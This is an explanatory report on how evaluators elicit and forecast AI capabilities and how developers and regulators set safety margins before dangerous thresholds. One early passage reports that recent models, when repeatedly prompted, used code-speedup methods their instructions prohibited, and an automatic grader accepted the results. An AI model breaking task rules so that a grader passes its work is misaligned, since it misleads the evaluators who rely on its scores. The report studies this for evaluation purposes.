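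Developers don't always succeed in preventing contamination. Anthropic removes training documents that closely match a benchmark and those that carry a marker identifying test material, but reworded questions and answers from the AIME mathematics competition still got through. On one question, Claude Opus 4.5's working ended with the sum of 27,903 and 32,768, which is 60,671, but the model gave the correct answer, 237. That answer evidently came from its training data rather than its working.

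Tuning on the test can also inflate a score. A team that tries dozens of prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one will benefit partly from luck. METR reduces this risk by choosing its scaffold on practice tasks and measuring performance on different ones.

Elicitation can raise a score above the ability the test is meant to measure. Anthropic used a scaffold that repeatedly asked its models whether they could do more to speed up some code. The instructions for two versions of the task prohibited certain methods. The repeated prompting often led recent models to use those methods anyway, and the automatic grader accepted the results. The scores then reflected the models' willingness to break the rules as well as their skill, and Anthropic stopped treating those two versions as reliable.

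## Can gains that nobody has found yet be estimated?

An evaluator who knows that a test was run without some technique can rerun it with that technique. That isn't possible if the technique costs too much to try or doesn't exist yet. Researchers have tried to estimate the gains from such techniques using fine-tuning experiments, patterns across many models, cheap test runs and the past pace of new techniques.

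### Fine-tuning weak models to predict stronger ones

Some abilities appear suddenly as models improve. Weaker models do no better than guessing, so their scores give a forecaster no trend to extend. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that when they fine-tuned models on a task, improvement began in weaker models than it did with prompting alone, and in weaker models still when they used more data. A forecaster can therefore measure how this starting point moves as the amount of data shrinks, and extend that trend to predict where improvement will begin for models given only a few examples in their prompts.

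Snell and colleagues measured a model's strength by its pre-training loss, *L*, which is lower for stronger models. They described performance on a task as:

performance = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

Here *B* is the score from guessing, *E* is the loss at which performance starts to improve, and *A* is how steeply it then rises. The starting point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

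*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*

The forecaster fits the constants *k*, α and *C* to the results. Suppose improvement begins at a loss of 2.05 with 1,000 examples and 1.95 with 100. If α is 1, each tenfold cut in data lowers *E* by 0.1, so with ten examples, few enough to fit in a prompt, improvement would begin at 1.85. The forecaster can then estimate how much training compute a model needs to reach that loss.

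The researchers tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. They fitted the formula to copies of the 3B model saved during its training, then checked the prediction against the larger models. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss. They then removed the strongest 3B copies to see how far ahead the method could predict.

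| Benchmark | Training compute at which the ability appeared, relative to the strongest model used |
|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday common sense) | 1.9 times |

Eli Lifland's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* assumes that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, these predictions reach between five months and a year ahead. This range may overstate their reach, because on GSM8K one prediction failed between two that succeeded, and the 3.9 figure includes the earlier success.

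Snell and colleagues also tried APPS, a set of programming problems on which Llama 2 70B scored 0.16%. They predicted that Llama 2 models would start to improve at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a Llama 2 model that large, so nobody can check the prediction.

The method predicts when an ability will begin to appear in models that receive only a prompt, not how strong it will become. A new technique could bring out the ability earlier. The method also needs training data for the task, and Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents that must combine many skills. They don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up its development.

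### Fitting the effect of a known technique across many models

A forecaster may also want to know how much an existing technique will add to a stronger model. A single model family usually has too few sizes to show a clear trend, so Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined 77 base models from 21 families. Their method has three steps:

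1. Collect each model's scores on standard benchmarks and summarise them in three numbers, which roughly represent general ability, reasoning and programming. These captured about 97% of the variation in scores.
2. Test the models on the task of interest with and without the technique.
3. Fit one S-shaped curve to the results without the technique and another to the results with it. The gap between the curves is the predicted gain for a model of given ability.

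Ruan and colleagues applied this to GSM8K, which they had left out of the first step. They fitted the curves to 47 models that had used no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of 30 models that had used more. The predictions were fairly accurate for plain prompting, for step-by-step prompting, and for a majority vote among five step-by-step answers. Step-by-step prompting helped much more as models improved, while the extra benefit of voting grew more slowly. Twelve well-chosen models gave almost the same curves as all 47, so the method doesn't require testing many models.

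The researchers also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up well, but the results the researchers highlight are for abilities such as arithmetic and unscrambling words, so these results are weaker evidence about enhancements.

The method can't estimate a technique's effect until someone has tried it on a range of models. Ruan and colleagues also left out fine-tuning and heavy use of inference compute, which produced much of the progress that followed. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) extends the approach to long agent runs. It uses a model's general abilities to predict its initial performance and how it improves during the run.

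A fitted gain can also become outdated. The curves for step-by-step prompting showed its value growing, but they describe base models that don't reason unless asked. Once developers trained models to reason by default, the prompt added little.

### Extending a success curve from cheap runs

Testing with very large budgets is expensive, so evaluators would like to predict the results from smaller ones. To predict the gain from repeated attempts, they need to know how the chance of success varies between tasks. Suppose a model solves half of a benchmark's tasks with one attempt at each. If it has a 50% chance on every task, a second attempt would raise the score to 75%. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, a second attempt would add nothing. Testing more tasks once each would not distinguish the two cases.

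Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that the same problem arises with any fixed number of attempts. The share of tasks still unsolved after *k* attempts is the average of (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance of solving a given task in one attempt. This share depends on the averages of *p*, *p*² and so on up to *p*^*k*, but an evaluator who makes *n* attempts per task can learn these averages only up to *p*^*n*. So, except in some special cases, the results don't determine the success rate for more than *n* attempts, no matter how many tasks the benchmark has.

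Singh and Singh used public data with 10,000 attempts at each of several hundred mathematics and programming problems. They calculated every failure rate at 1,000 attempts that would be consistent with the results of 16 attempts. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the highest possible rate was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. With the results of 64 attempts, the range shrank to about 3% on one mathematics benchmark and almost to a single value on another. A large ratio can still mean a small difference in percentage points if failure is rare. The ranges assume an unlimited number of similar tasks, so a real evaluator would face additional uncertainty.

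#### Assuming a shape for the curve

A forecaster who wants a single prediction has to assume something about the missing information. A common approach is to plot the success rate on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can mislead, because the early part of the curve mostly reflects easier tasks, while the later part depends on hard tasks that the model has rarely solved. The points on the curve are also not independent, because they come from the same attempts.

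Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that the chance of success varies between tasks according to a beta distribution, a curve whose shape is set by two numbers, α and β. They fit both numbers to how often the model solved each task. If α is 1 and β is 19, for example, the average chance of success is 5%, and the expected share of unsolved tasks after *k* attempts at each is 19/(19 + *k*). With 50 attempts, the model would solve about 72% of the tasks, compared with 92% if its chance were 5% on every task.

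The method also gives more attempts to the hardest problems, because these largely determine the result at high *k*. With 10,000 attempts spread over a whole benchmark, it predicted the results of 10,000 attempts per problem more accurately than older methods did.

The beta distribution can still be wrong. On Singh and Singh's GSM8K data, it underestimated the failure rate at 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85. The model solved one of the 127 problems in only 13 of 10,000 attempts and each of the others in more than 20%, and a smooth curve fits a single outlier poorly. The actual failure rate was only about 0.2%, so the error hardly matters for an average score, but it matters more if the one hard task is the dangerous one.

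A curve fitted to current models may not describe future ones either. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) models success on programming problems as a function of training compute and the number of attempts, and finds that extra attempts help more as training compute grows.

Evaluators face a related problem when the danger comes from rare prompts rather than repeated attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) fits a line to the ten prompts in a small test that were most likely to produce an unwanted behaviour. It extends the line to estimate how likely the worst prompt among, say, a million would be to produce that behaviour. This can fail if the small test has nothing resembling the worst prompts.

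#### Predicting one long run

These formulas for repeated attempts assume that the model starts from scratch each time. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which the model learns from earlier attempts, so their approach doesn't apply to an agent that works on one task for millions of tokens.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, looks at individual tasks in long runs. The average success rate rises smoothly with the logarithm of the token budget, but success on each task becomes likely over a fairly narrow range of budgets. Suppose that ten tasks in a set of 100 become solvable at around 100,000 tokens, ten more at a million and ten more at 10 million. The average then rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase. A test that stops at a million tokens can't show whether the next ten tasks need 10 million or whether the model can't solve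 them at any budget.

Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart using only 20 runs that stopped at a million tokens. The full evaluation allowed 50 million tokens for each of 535 runs, more than a thousand times as many in total. But knowing which model is better isn't enough to predict its score at 50 million tokens, and they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve.

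Extending the early slope can overestimate or underestimate later gains. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated smaller token budgets by checking how many tokens each recorded run had used when it succeeded. On Cybench, two models' success rates were almost flat over the early part of the budget, so there was little slope to extrapolate.

On open-ended tasks, by contrast, the early slope would overestimate later gains, because agents slow down. *When Agents Slow Down* measures this slowdown against the gains from independent attempts. The best of *k* equally good independent attempts beats one fresh attempt with odds of *k* to 1, which is a lead of 400 × log₁₀ *k* points on the Elo scale, so ten times as many attempts add 400 points. After an agent slows down, its own score no longer rises faster than this.

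MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off as token budgets increased in models from every period it examined, but that newer models levelled off at larger budgets. A forecaster who relied on older models would therefore underestimate the budget at which newer ones level off. As of July 2026, AISI still listed how to predict high-budget performance from lower-budget runs as an open question.

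### Projecting the pace of new techniques

The methods so far need a particular task or technique. In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to estimate how fast enhancements improve in general. They worked with SaferAI, which assesses AI risks, and wanted to know how much more capable a model would become after someone stole it or its developer released the weights.

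They started from the review by Davidson and colleagues, added a few techniques, and kept its measure, compute-equivalent gain. They counted a technique as an enhancement if it cost at most 10% of the original training and multiplied inference costs by at most 100. Because a technique may help with only some tasks, they adjusted each gain to reflect an imagined average task. For example, they estimated that WebGPT's browser gave a gain of about 20 on question answering, one of five types of task they considered important. They judged that it also helped a little with other tasks, so they multiplied 20 by two-fifths to get 8.

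To allow for overlap between techniques, they raised the smaller gain to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the larger one. Solved examples had a gain of 26 and step-by-step reasoning a gain of 3. With a power of 0.5, the combined gain was 26 × √3, or about 45, instead of 26 × 3, or 78.

They then combined five categories of enhancement, from the largest gain, *C*₀, to the smallest, *C*₄:

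total gain = *C*₀ × *C*₁^*M* × *C*₂^(*M*²) × *C*₃^(*M*³) × *C*₄^(*M*⁴)

They set *M* at 0.6, partly by intuition. Their totals for late 2023 were 169 for data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into a gain of about 45,000, whereas multiplying them would give more than 800 million.

Lifland and colleagues fitted a line through the totals over time, which gave a central estimate of tenfold growth a year. Other plausible values of *M* gave anything from fourfold to 40-fold. The researchers asked readers not to take the central figure too seriously, because so many of the inputs were guesses.

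The estimate may be too high because of selective reporting and because later techniques tended to use more compute. It may be too low because it omits techniques whose gains nobody had measured. Lifland and colleagues expected the main biases to roughly cancel out, but gave no strong evidence for this.

The biggest problem is that no single model may benefit from all these gains. Lifland and colleagues point out that enhancements could hardly make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which limits GPT-2's possible gain on that task to less than 10,000. Their formula's total for 2023 already exceeds that limit. They recommend experiments that keep the model fixed and measure its performance directly as researchers add techniques.

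#### How the forecast compares with later estimates

Lifland's later best guess was that all software progress, including better pre-training, was equivalent to multiplying compute by about 6.3 each year. Progress was about 2.5- to 3.5-fold on several general measures and apparently more than tenfold in mathematics and coding. If those figures are right, an estimate of tenfold a year from enhancements alone was too high for an average task. Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold a year for post-training also suggests this, although MIRI's estimates of 16- to 60-fold for total progress would allow a higher figure.

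Progress was faster in the fields where reinforcement learning worked best. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that the steps from o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o3 each improved competitive programming and mathematics by about one standard deviation. It also estimates, with wide error bars, that one standard deviation corresponds to about ten times as much effective compute. The two steps together would then equal about a 100-fold increase in effective compute in only about seven months, from September 2024 to April 2025. Part of that gain came from using more compute for training, since OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much as o1.

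These comparisons are indirect because most later estimates compare new models with old ones, while Lifland and colleagues wanted to know how much a model someone already has would improve.

### Is the score still rising when the work stops?

Evaluators can also record the score after each day of work or each new technique to see whether it is still rising. If the last several attempts added nothing, similar ones are less likely to help, though a different idea still might.

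AISI published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025. It is also developing "minimum informative budgets" for tokens, based on whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as its budget grows. METR (2026) notes that a score at one fixed level of spending is enough for most purposes if performance levels off early, but is less useful if performance keeps rising.

Evaluators need to measure these returns on tasks they haven't used for tuning, or they may mistake a better fit to the test for untapped ability in the model.

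Independent teams provide better evidence about undiscovered gains than one team that keeps refining its own idea. Suppose two teams work separately with the same model on 100 tasks. Each solves 40, and 32 of these are solved by both, so the second team solves 80% of the tasks the first team solves. If it also solves 80% of all the tasks the model can solve, the model can solve about 50. Together the teams solve 48, so they miss about two. If both teams solved only 20 of the same tasks, the same calculation would give 80 solvable tasks, of which they would miss 20.

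Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. With AI models, the estimate is probably too low, because different teams tend to find the same easy solutions and use the same published techniques. Prizes can attract teams with more varied ideas, but they can't ensure that anyone will find the best one.

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games show how much a second team can add. OpenAI nearly tripled the score with two changes to the settings, and an outside team's scaffold, Schema, then scored 57 points higher than that. An evaluator who had seen only OpenAI's gain might reasonably have thought that the main problem was fixed.

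### Would these methods have predicted reasoning models?

OpenAI released the reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek and Anthropic had released their own reasoning models by early 2025. Most of the methods above would not have predicted the gain from reasoning training. Snell and colleagues link ability to pre-training loss, but reasoning training improves a model after pre-training. Ruan and colleagues fitted the effect of asking a model to reason, not of training it to do so. Tests of older models with longer outputs would also have missed much of the gain, because models learned to use longer outputs well through reasoning training.

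A projection of the general pace does better, because it doesn't depend on knowing the technique. Epoch AI's central estimate of the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning models is about 10, which is what Lifland and colleagues' central forecast allows for one year. However, GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and the full version of o1 only seven months later. The table shows how much gain each of their growth rates would have allowed in those seven months, and how long each would take to cover a gain of 10 or 100.

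| Assumed growth per year | Allowance after 7 months | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.2 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 6.3-fold | 2.9 | 15 months | 30 months |
| 10-fold | 3.8 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 40-fold | 8.6 | 7.5 months | 15 months |

Even the fastest rate falls slightly short after seven months. For someone planning a year ahead, the central rate would have covered the average gain, but not the gains of up to 100 that Epoch AI found on some benchmarks. On other benchmarks, reasoning training added nothing, so no allowance was needed. The forecast covers only an average task, so it can't be used to tell in advance which benchmarks will see large gains and which will see none.

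Reasoning training also no longer fits the forecast's definition of an enhancement, which sets a limit of 10% of training costs. It may have exceeded that limit from the start, and by July 2025 xAI was using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

Reasoning training, in which models learn from answers that a computer can check, wasn't entirely new. Lifland and colleagues' list includes a 2022 method in which a model writes programming puzzles and solutions, then learns from the solutions that a computer finds correct. But they judged that this method would add nothing to the other techniques on their list. Even with a complete list of existing techniques, forecasters would still have had to recognise which one would become important at a larger scale.

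A projection of the pace can also be too high. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord suggests that long-run progress may consist of a series of S-curves, with a new way of using compute taking over as the previous one runs out. Nobody knows whether the next one will arrive before the current one runs out. There have been too few changes as large as reasoning training to estimate how often they occur.

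## How much safety margin do developers and regulators leave?

Nobody can reliably predict the next large enhancement, but developers can prepare for it by putting protections in place while a model's measured ability is still below the level they consider dangerous. The gap between the measured ability and that level is the safety margin. The protections include filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of users, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights.

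### The arithmetic of a margin

Suppose that experts would consider a model dangerous if it could complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks. The developer's best test result is 40%, and the next test is six months away. Before releasing the model without extra protections, the developer has to estimate how much today's test missed and how much new enhancements will add in those six months. If the estimates are 5 and 10 points, the model could reach 55% before anyone tests it again, which is still below the danger level. With those estimates, the developer should act on any score of 45% or more:

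alert level = danger level − (shortfall in today's test + gain before the next test)

A developer who sets an alert level is therefore forecasting headroom. Setting it at 45% assumes that the model will gain less than 15 points before the next test, and waiting for a score of 60% assumes no headroom. Either forecast can easily be wrong. On the harder GAIA questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 14 to 28 points, and a 28-point gain would take the model in this example to 68%. If the protections take three months to build, the margin also has to cover the gains in those months.

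### Anthropic's first margin

Anthropic (2023) quantified its safety margin in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment to match protections to a model's abilities. It measured this margin in effective compute, roughly the training compute a model would have needed without improvements in training techniques. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and aimed to set the alert level at a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous model.

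In the worst case, a model that just missed the alert could therefore grow fourfold before the next test, leaving a margin of only 1.5 (6 divided by 4) below the danger level to cover enhancements that the test had missed. Anthropic also planned to retest every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. If enhancements improve models threefold a year, as Anthropic has informally estimated, they add a factor of 1.3 in three months, which fits within that 1.5 margin. At the tenfold rate that Lifland and colleagues projected, they add a factor of 1.8, which exceeds it. A technique worth a factor of 10, like reasoning training, would exceed even the full sixfold margin.

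Anthropic added this margin to an already demanding standard for elicitation. It counted a model as dangerous if the model had certain abilities immediately or could gain them from post-training techniques that cost less than 1% of what its training cost. Most of the fine-tuning in the 2023 review by Davidson and colleagues fell below that threshold. But Anthropic could apply only the techniques it knew about, so the margin still had to cover undiscovered ones.

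#### Counting one success in ten as a pass

Anthropic also built a margin into the scoring of its autonomy tests, which looked for early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help. Each task would take an expert about two to eight hours. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the alert level if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic reasoned that if a model succeeds 10% of the time, someone could probably improve it to succeed much more often. Qu's later experiments support this, since reinforcement learning greatly improved a model that had succeeded only occasionally.

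A model with a 10% chance of success on each try has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten. The policy listed five example tasks, so the model had to pass three of them. A model with a 10% chance per try on every task would trigger the alert about 77% of the time. A model with a 2% chance per try would trigger it only about 5% of the time, although a user who made 100 tries at a task and could tell when one had worked would succeed 87% of the time. The rule was fairly good at catching abilities that appeared in one try out of ten, but it would usually miss much rarer ones.

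Each attempt could use about $1,000 of inference, roughly the cost of an expert's working day. This budget was generous even by recent standards, and far more than AISI later paid for its 50-million-token runs. Anthropic also said it would raise the budget to account for known improvements it had not yet implemented.

### How the numbers disappeared

Anthropic had trouble following its own rules in the first year. Its review of that year lists one round of tests that finished three days late, and others that lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting or choosing the best of several answers (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not predict a margin with confidence. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

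In October 2024, Anthropic dropped both the sixfold margin and the 1% figure. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was too immature to set a precise margin, and specific methods could become outdated as research advanced. Anthropic also lengthened the interval for post-training enhancements from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over good testing.

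Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set a burden of proof instead of a numerical margin. The company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous level "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", meaning techniques that a group with moderate resources could use. Anthropic had to test versions of the model without safety training, consider the scaffolds and fine-tuning that realistic attackers could use, and informally forecast the gains expected before the next full test. If it could not show that the model was far enough below the danger level, it had to apply the stronger protections anyway.

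This approach lets the margin vary with the evidence, but outsiders can't easily check the judgement behind it. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach its threshold for automating AI research. The company said that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which its policy required only above the threshold.

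### The rules in late 2026

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Version 3.4, from July 2026, specifies neither elicitation techniques nor a numerical margin. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating risks, and it publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly available models every three to six months. Each report describes the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a discovery made just after that date could go unreported for about seven months. Anthropic also publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed, or when it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

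OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more specific about elicitation. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, using the model's strongest settings and the best scaffolds available, and adds fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The framework gives no numerical margin, but OpenAI can act when it is uncertain about a model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached "Critical", the framework's highest risk level. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

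Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the arithmetic above. For each critical capability level, the company sets an alert threshold intended to warn it if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. It calls the gap between the threshold and the critical level a "safety buffer" but doesn't say how large it is. It aims to test models with the scaffolding and inference compute that people are likely to use. If a model triggers the alert but still seems far from the critical level, the company may move the threshold. That makes sense when a test proves too easy, but it also lets the company change the margin after a model has triggered the alert.

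The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and enforcement begins a year later. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must include an appropriate safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that did not bring out the model's full capabilities, and safeguards that fail.

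Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code as requiring elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches the abilities of people who might misuse the model. Companies must also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now, and explain their assumptions. This forecast covers a company's future models, not what enhancements will do to an existing one.

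| Rules | Required elicitation | Stated margin | What leads to a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No particular techniques | None | Every three to six months, or a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Strongest settings, few refusals, best available scaffolds | No number | A new frontier model, an unexpectedly large gain from an update, or a major change in access |
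| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Appropriate scaffolding and inference compute | A buffer of unspecified size | A new frontier model, or an updated one whose gains could undermine the earlier conclusion |
| European Commission, July 2025 | At least state of the art | "Appropriate", with no number | Grounds to doubt the earlier conclusion, and every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |

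The last column matters most for enhancements that outsiders develop. If a new scaffold improved performance on a dangerous task as much as Schema improved GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a rule that requires tests only for new models or updates would not require another one. Google DeepMind might still notice the improvement while monitoring its released models, and Anthropic could include it in its regular reports if its testers tried the new scaffold. The EU's Code covers this case directly. Its examples of changes that can require a new assessment include access to more tools and an increase in inference compute.

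### Why compute thresholds miss cheap enhancements

Some rules depend on training compute because developers can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and so needs the strictest oversight, if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

Suppose a model took 8 × 10^24 operations to train, just below the threshold of 10^25. A developer then fine-tunes it with another 1% of that compute and achieves a compute-equivalent gain of 5. The model now performs like one trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, four times the threshold, but its total training compute is only 8.08 × 10^24. A better scaffold or a larger token budget would add nothing to that total.

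The EU also uses training compute to decide when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the usual limit at a third of the original model's training compute. Few enhancements come close to that limit. Even the reasoning training that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1 took only about 20% as much compute as the base model's pre-training. Another company could therefore have done that training without becoming the resulting model's provider.

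A higher limit means that small companies don't have to assess an entire model because they adapted it for customer service. It also leaves most of the responsibility for anticipating enhancements with the original developer. Under the Code, that developer should consider the software that others may build around the model and the computing power they may give it, as far as it can reasonably foresee these.

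Compute thresholds can also include too many models. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, and they recommend that the Commission raise the threshold or explore thresholds based partly on capabilities. A higher compute threshold would focus oversight on the largest training runs but exempt more models that cheap enhancements could make dangerous. A capability threshold could cover those models if the tests included the relevant enhancements.

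### Hosted models and downloadable weights

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct a margin that proves too small, because it can see how people use the model, retest it when a new technique appears, and add filters or restrict access. In 2023, Anthropic planned that if it learned a released model could pass tests it had previously failed, the company would stop offering the model to new customers, check existing uses for serious risks and add safeguards where necessary. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would replace a model with a weaker one if it could not otherwise reduce the risk enough.

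The safety margin for a hosted model therefore has to last only until the developer can retest the model and respond. Theft is the main exception, because a thief can keep enhancing a stolen model where the developer can't observe it. Anthropic's 2025 policy took into account both theft and fine-tuning by customers through the company's own service.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't recall them or see how people use them. The developer could still use a later test to warn the public, but couldn't restore those protections. The safety margin therefore has to cover all the enhancements people will find for as long as they use the model. If enhancements improve models threefold a year, they improve a model by a factor of 1.7 in six months and 27 in three years. At tenfold a year, the factors are about 3 and 1,000. Enhancements probably can't improve any one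 model by as much as the three-year figures, but the developer has to estimate the limit before release and can't correct the margin afterward.

Users can also fine-tune away a downloaded model's refusals. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a model with dangerous abilities might never pass its tests for safe release if people could download the weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss only after running worst-case fine-tuning tests on it. Google DeepMind allows an open release if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

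A released model can become less dangerous over time as well as more capable. Defenders may fix the software flaws it could exploit, and Anthropic's first policy allowed the company to relax its protections for a model if defences improved. Whether a released model becomes more dangerous depends on whether its capabilities grow faster than defences improve.

### The case against large margins

Developers who leave a large margin take precautions before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous, and those precautions hinder useful work. Filters for biological threats, for example, can block a vaccine researcher's legitimate questions. Strong security slows down a developer's own staff, and a pause delays useful products.

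A rough calculation shows how much earlier a safety margin would make protections start. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software progress is equivalent to another 6.3-fold, as Lifland has estimated. Effective compute then grows about 28-fold a year, and a sixfold margin makes protections start about six months earlier than no margin would. A 40-fold margin, enough for a fourfold test interval and an enhancement equivalent to 10 times more effective compute, makes them start about 13 months earlier. If a company's competitors leave no margin, those 13 months could span more than a full generation of models.

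Anthropic makes the related argument in its 2026 policy that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic has therefore dropped its promise to meet its strictest safety standards regardless of what its competitors do.

There is also no agreed way to set the size of a margin. *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that Anthropic's rule of a 10% success rate on half the tasks is hard to translate into a level of risk to society. It recommends defining thresholds by the added probability of harm, such as a 0.01-percentage-point increase in the chance of a biological catastrophe. That would make the goal clearer, but evaluators would still have to work out which test score corresponds to it. A poorly chosen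 margin could also trigger an alert for every new model, and staff might stop taking the alerts seriously.

Uncertainty about the right size is a poor reason to leave no margin, however, because enhancements have raised models' scores so often that zero is one of the least plausible sizes. Firm commitments can also speed up safety work. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who helped develop the idea of these policies, describes one of their original goals as making companies work urgently on protections. A company that can't train a more capable model until its security is ready has a strong reason to improve that security.

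*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make promises it won't keep. But GovAI worries that other developers will use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Developers can make a safety margin easier to maintain. Google DeepMind now tracks some risks at lower capability levels and applies proportionate protections there, so an early warning doesn't have to trigger the most burdensome measures. Anthropic keeps its protections against biological and chemical weapons in place permanently, which makes underestimating a model's abilities in those fields less dangerous. More frequent tests also allow a smaller margin, provided that testers try the new techniques each time. If gains from enhancements grow tenfold a year, they grow by a factor of about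 3 in six months but only 1.8 in three months. Developers could also publish the gain they expect before the next test, so that outsiders could later compare it with the gain people achieved.
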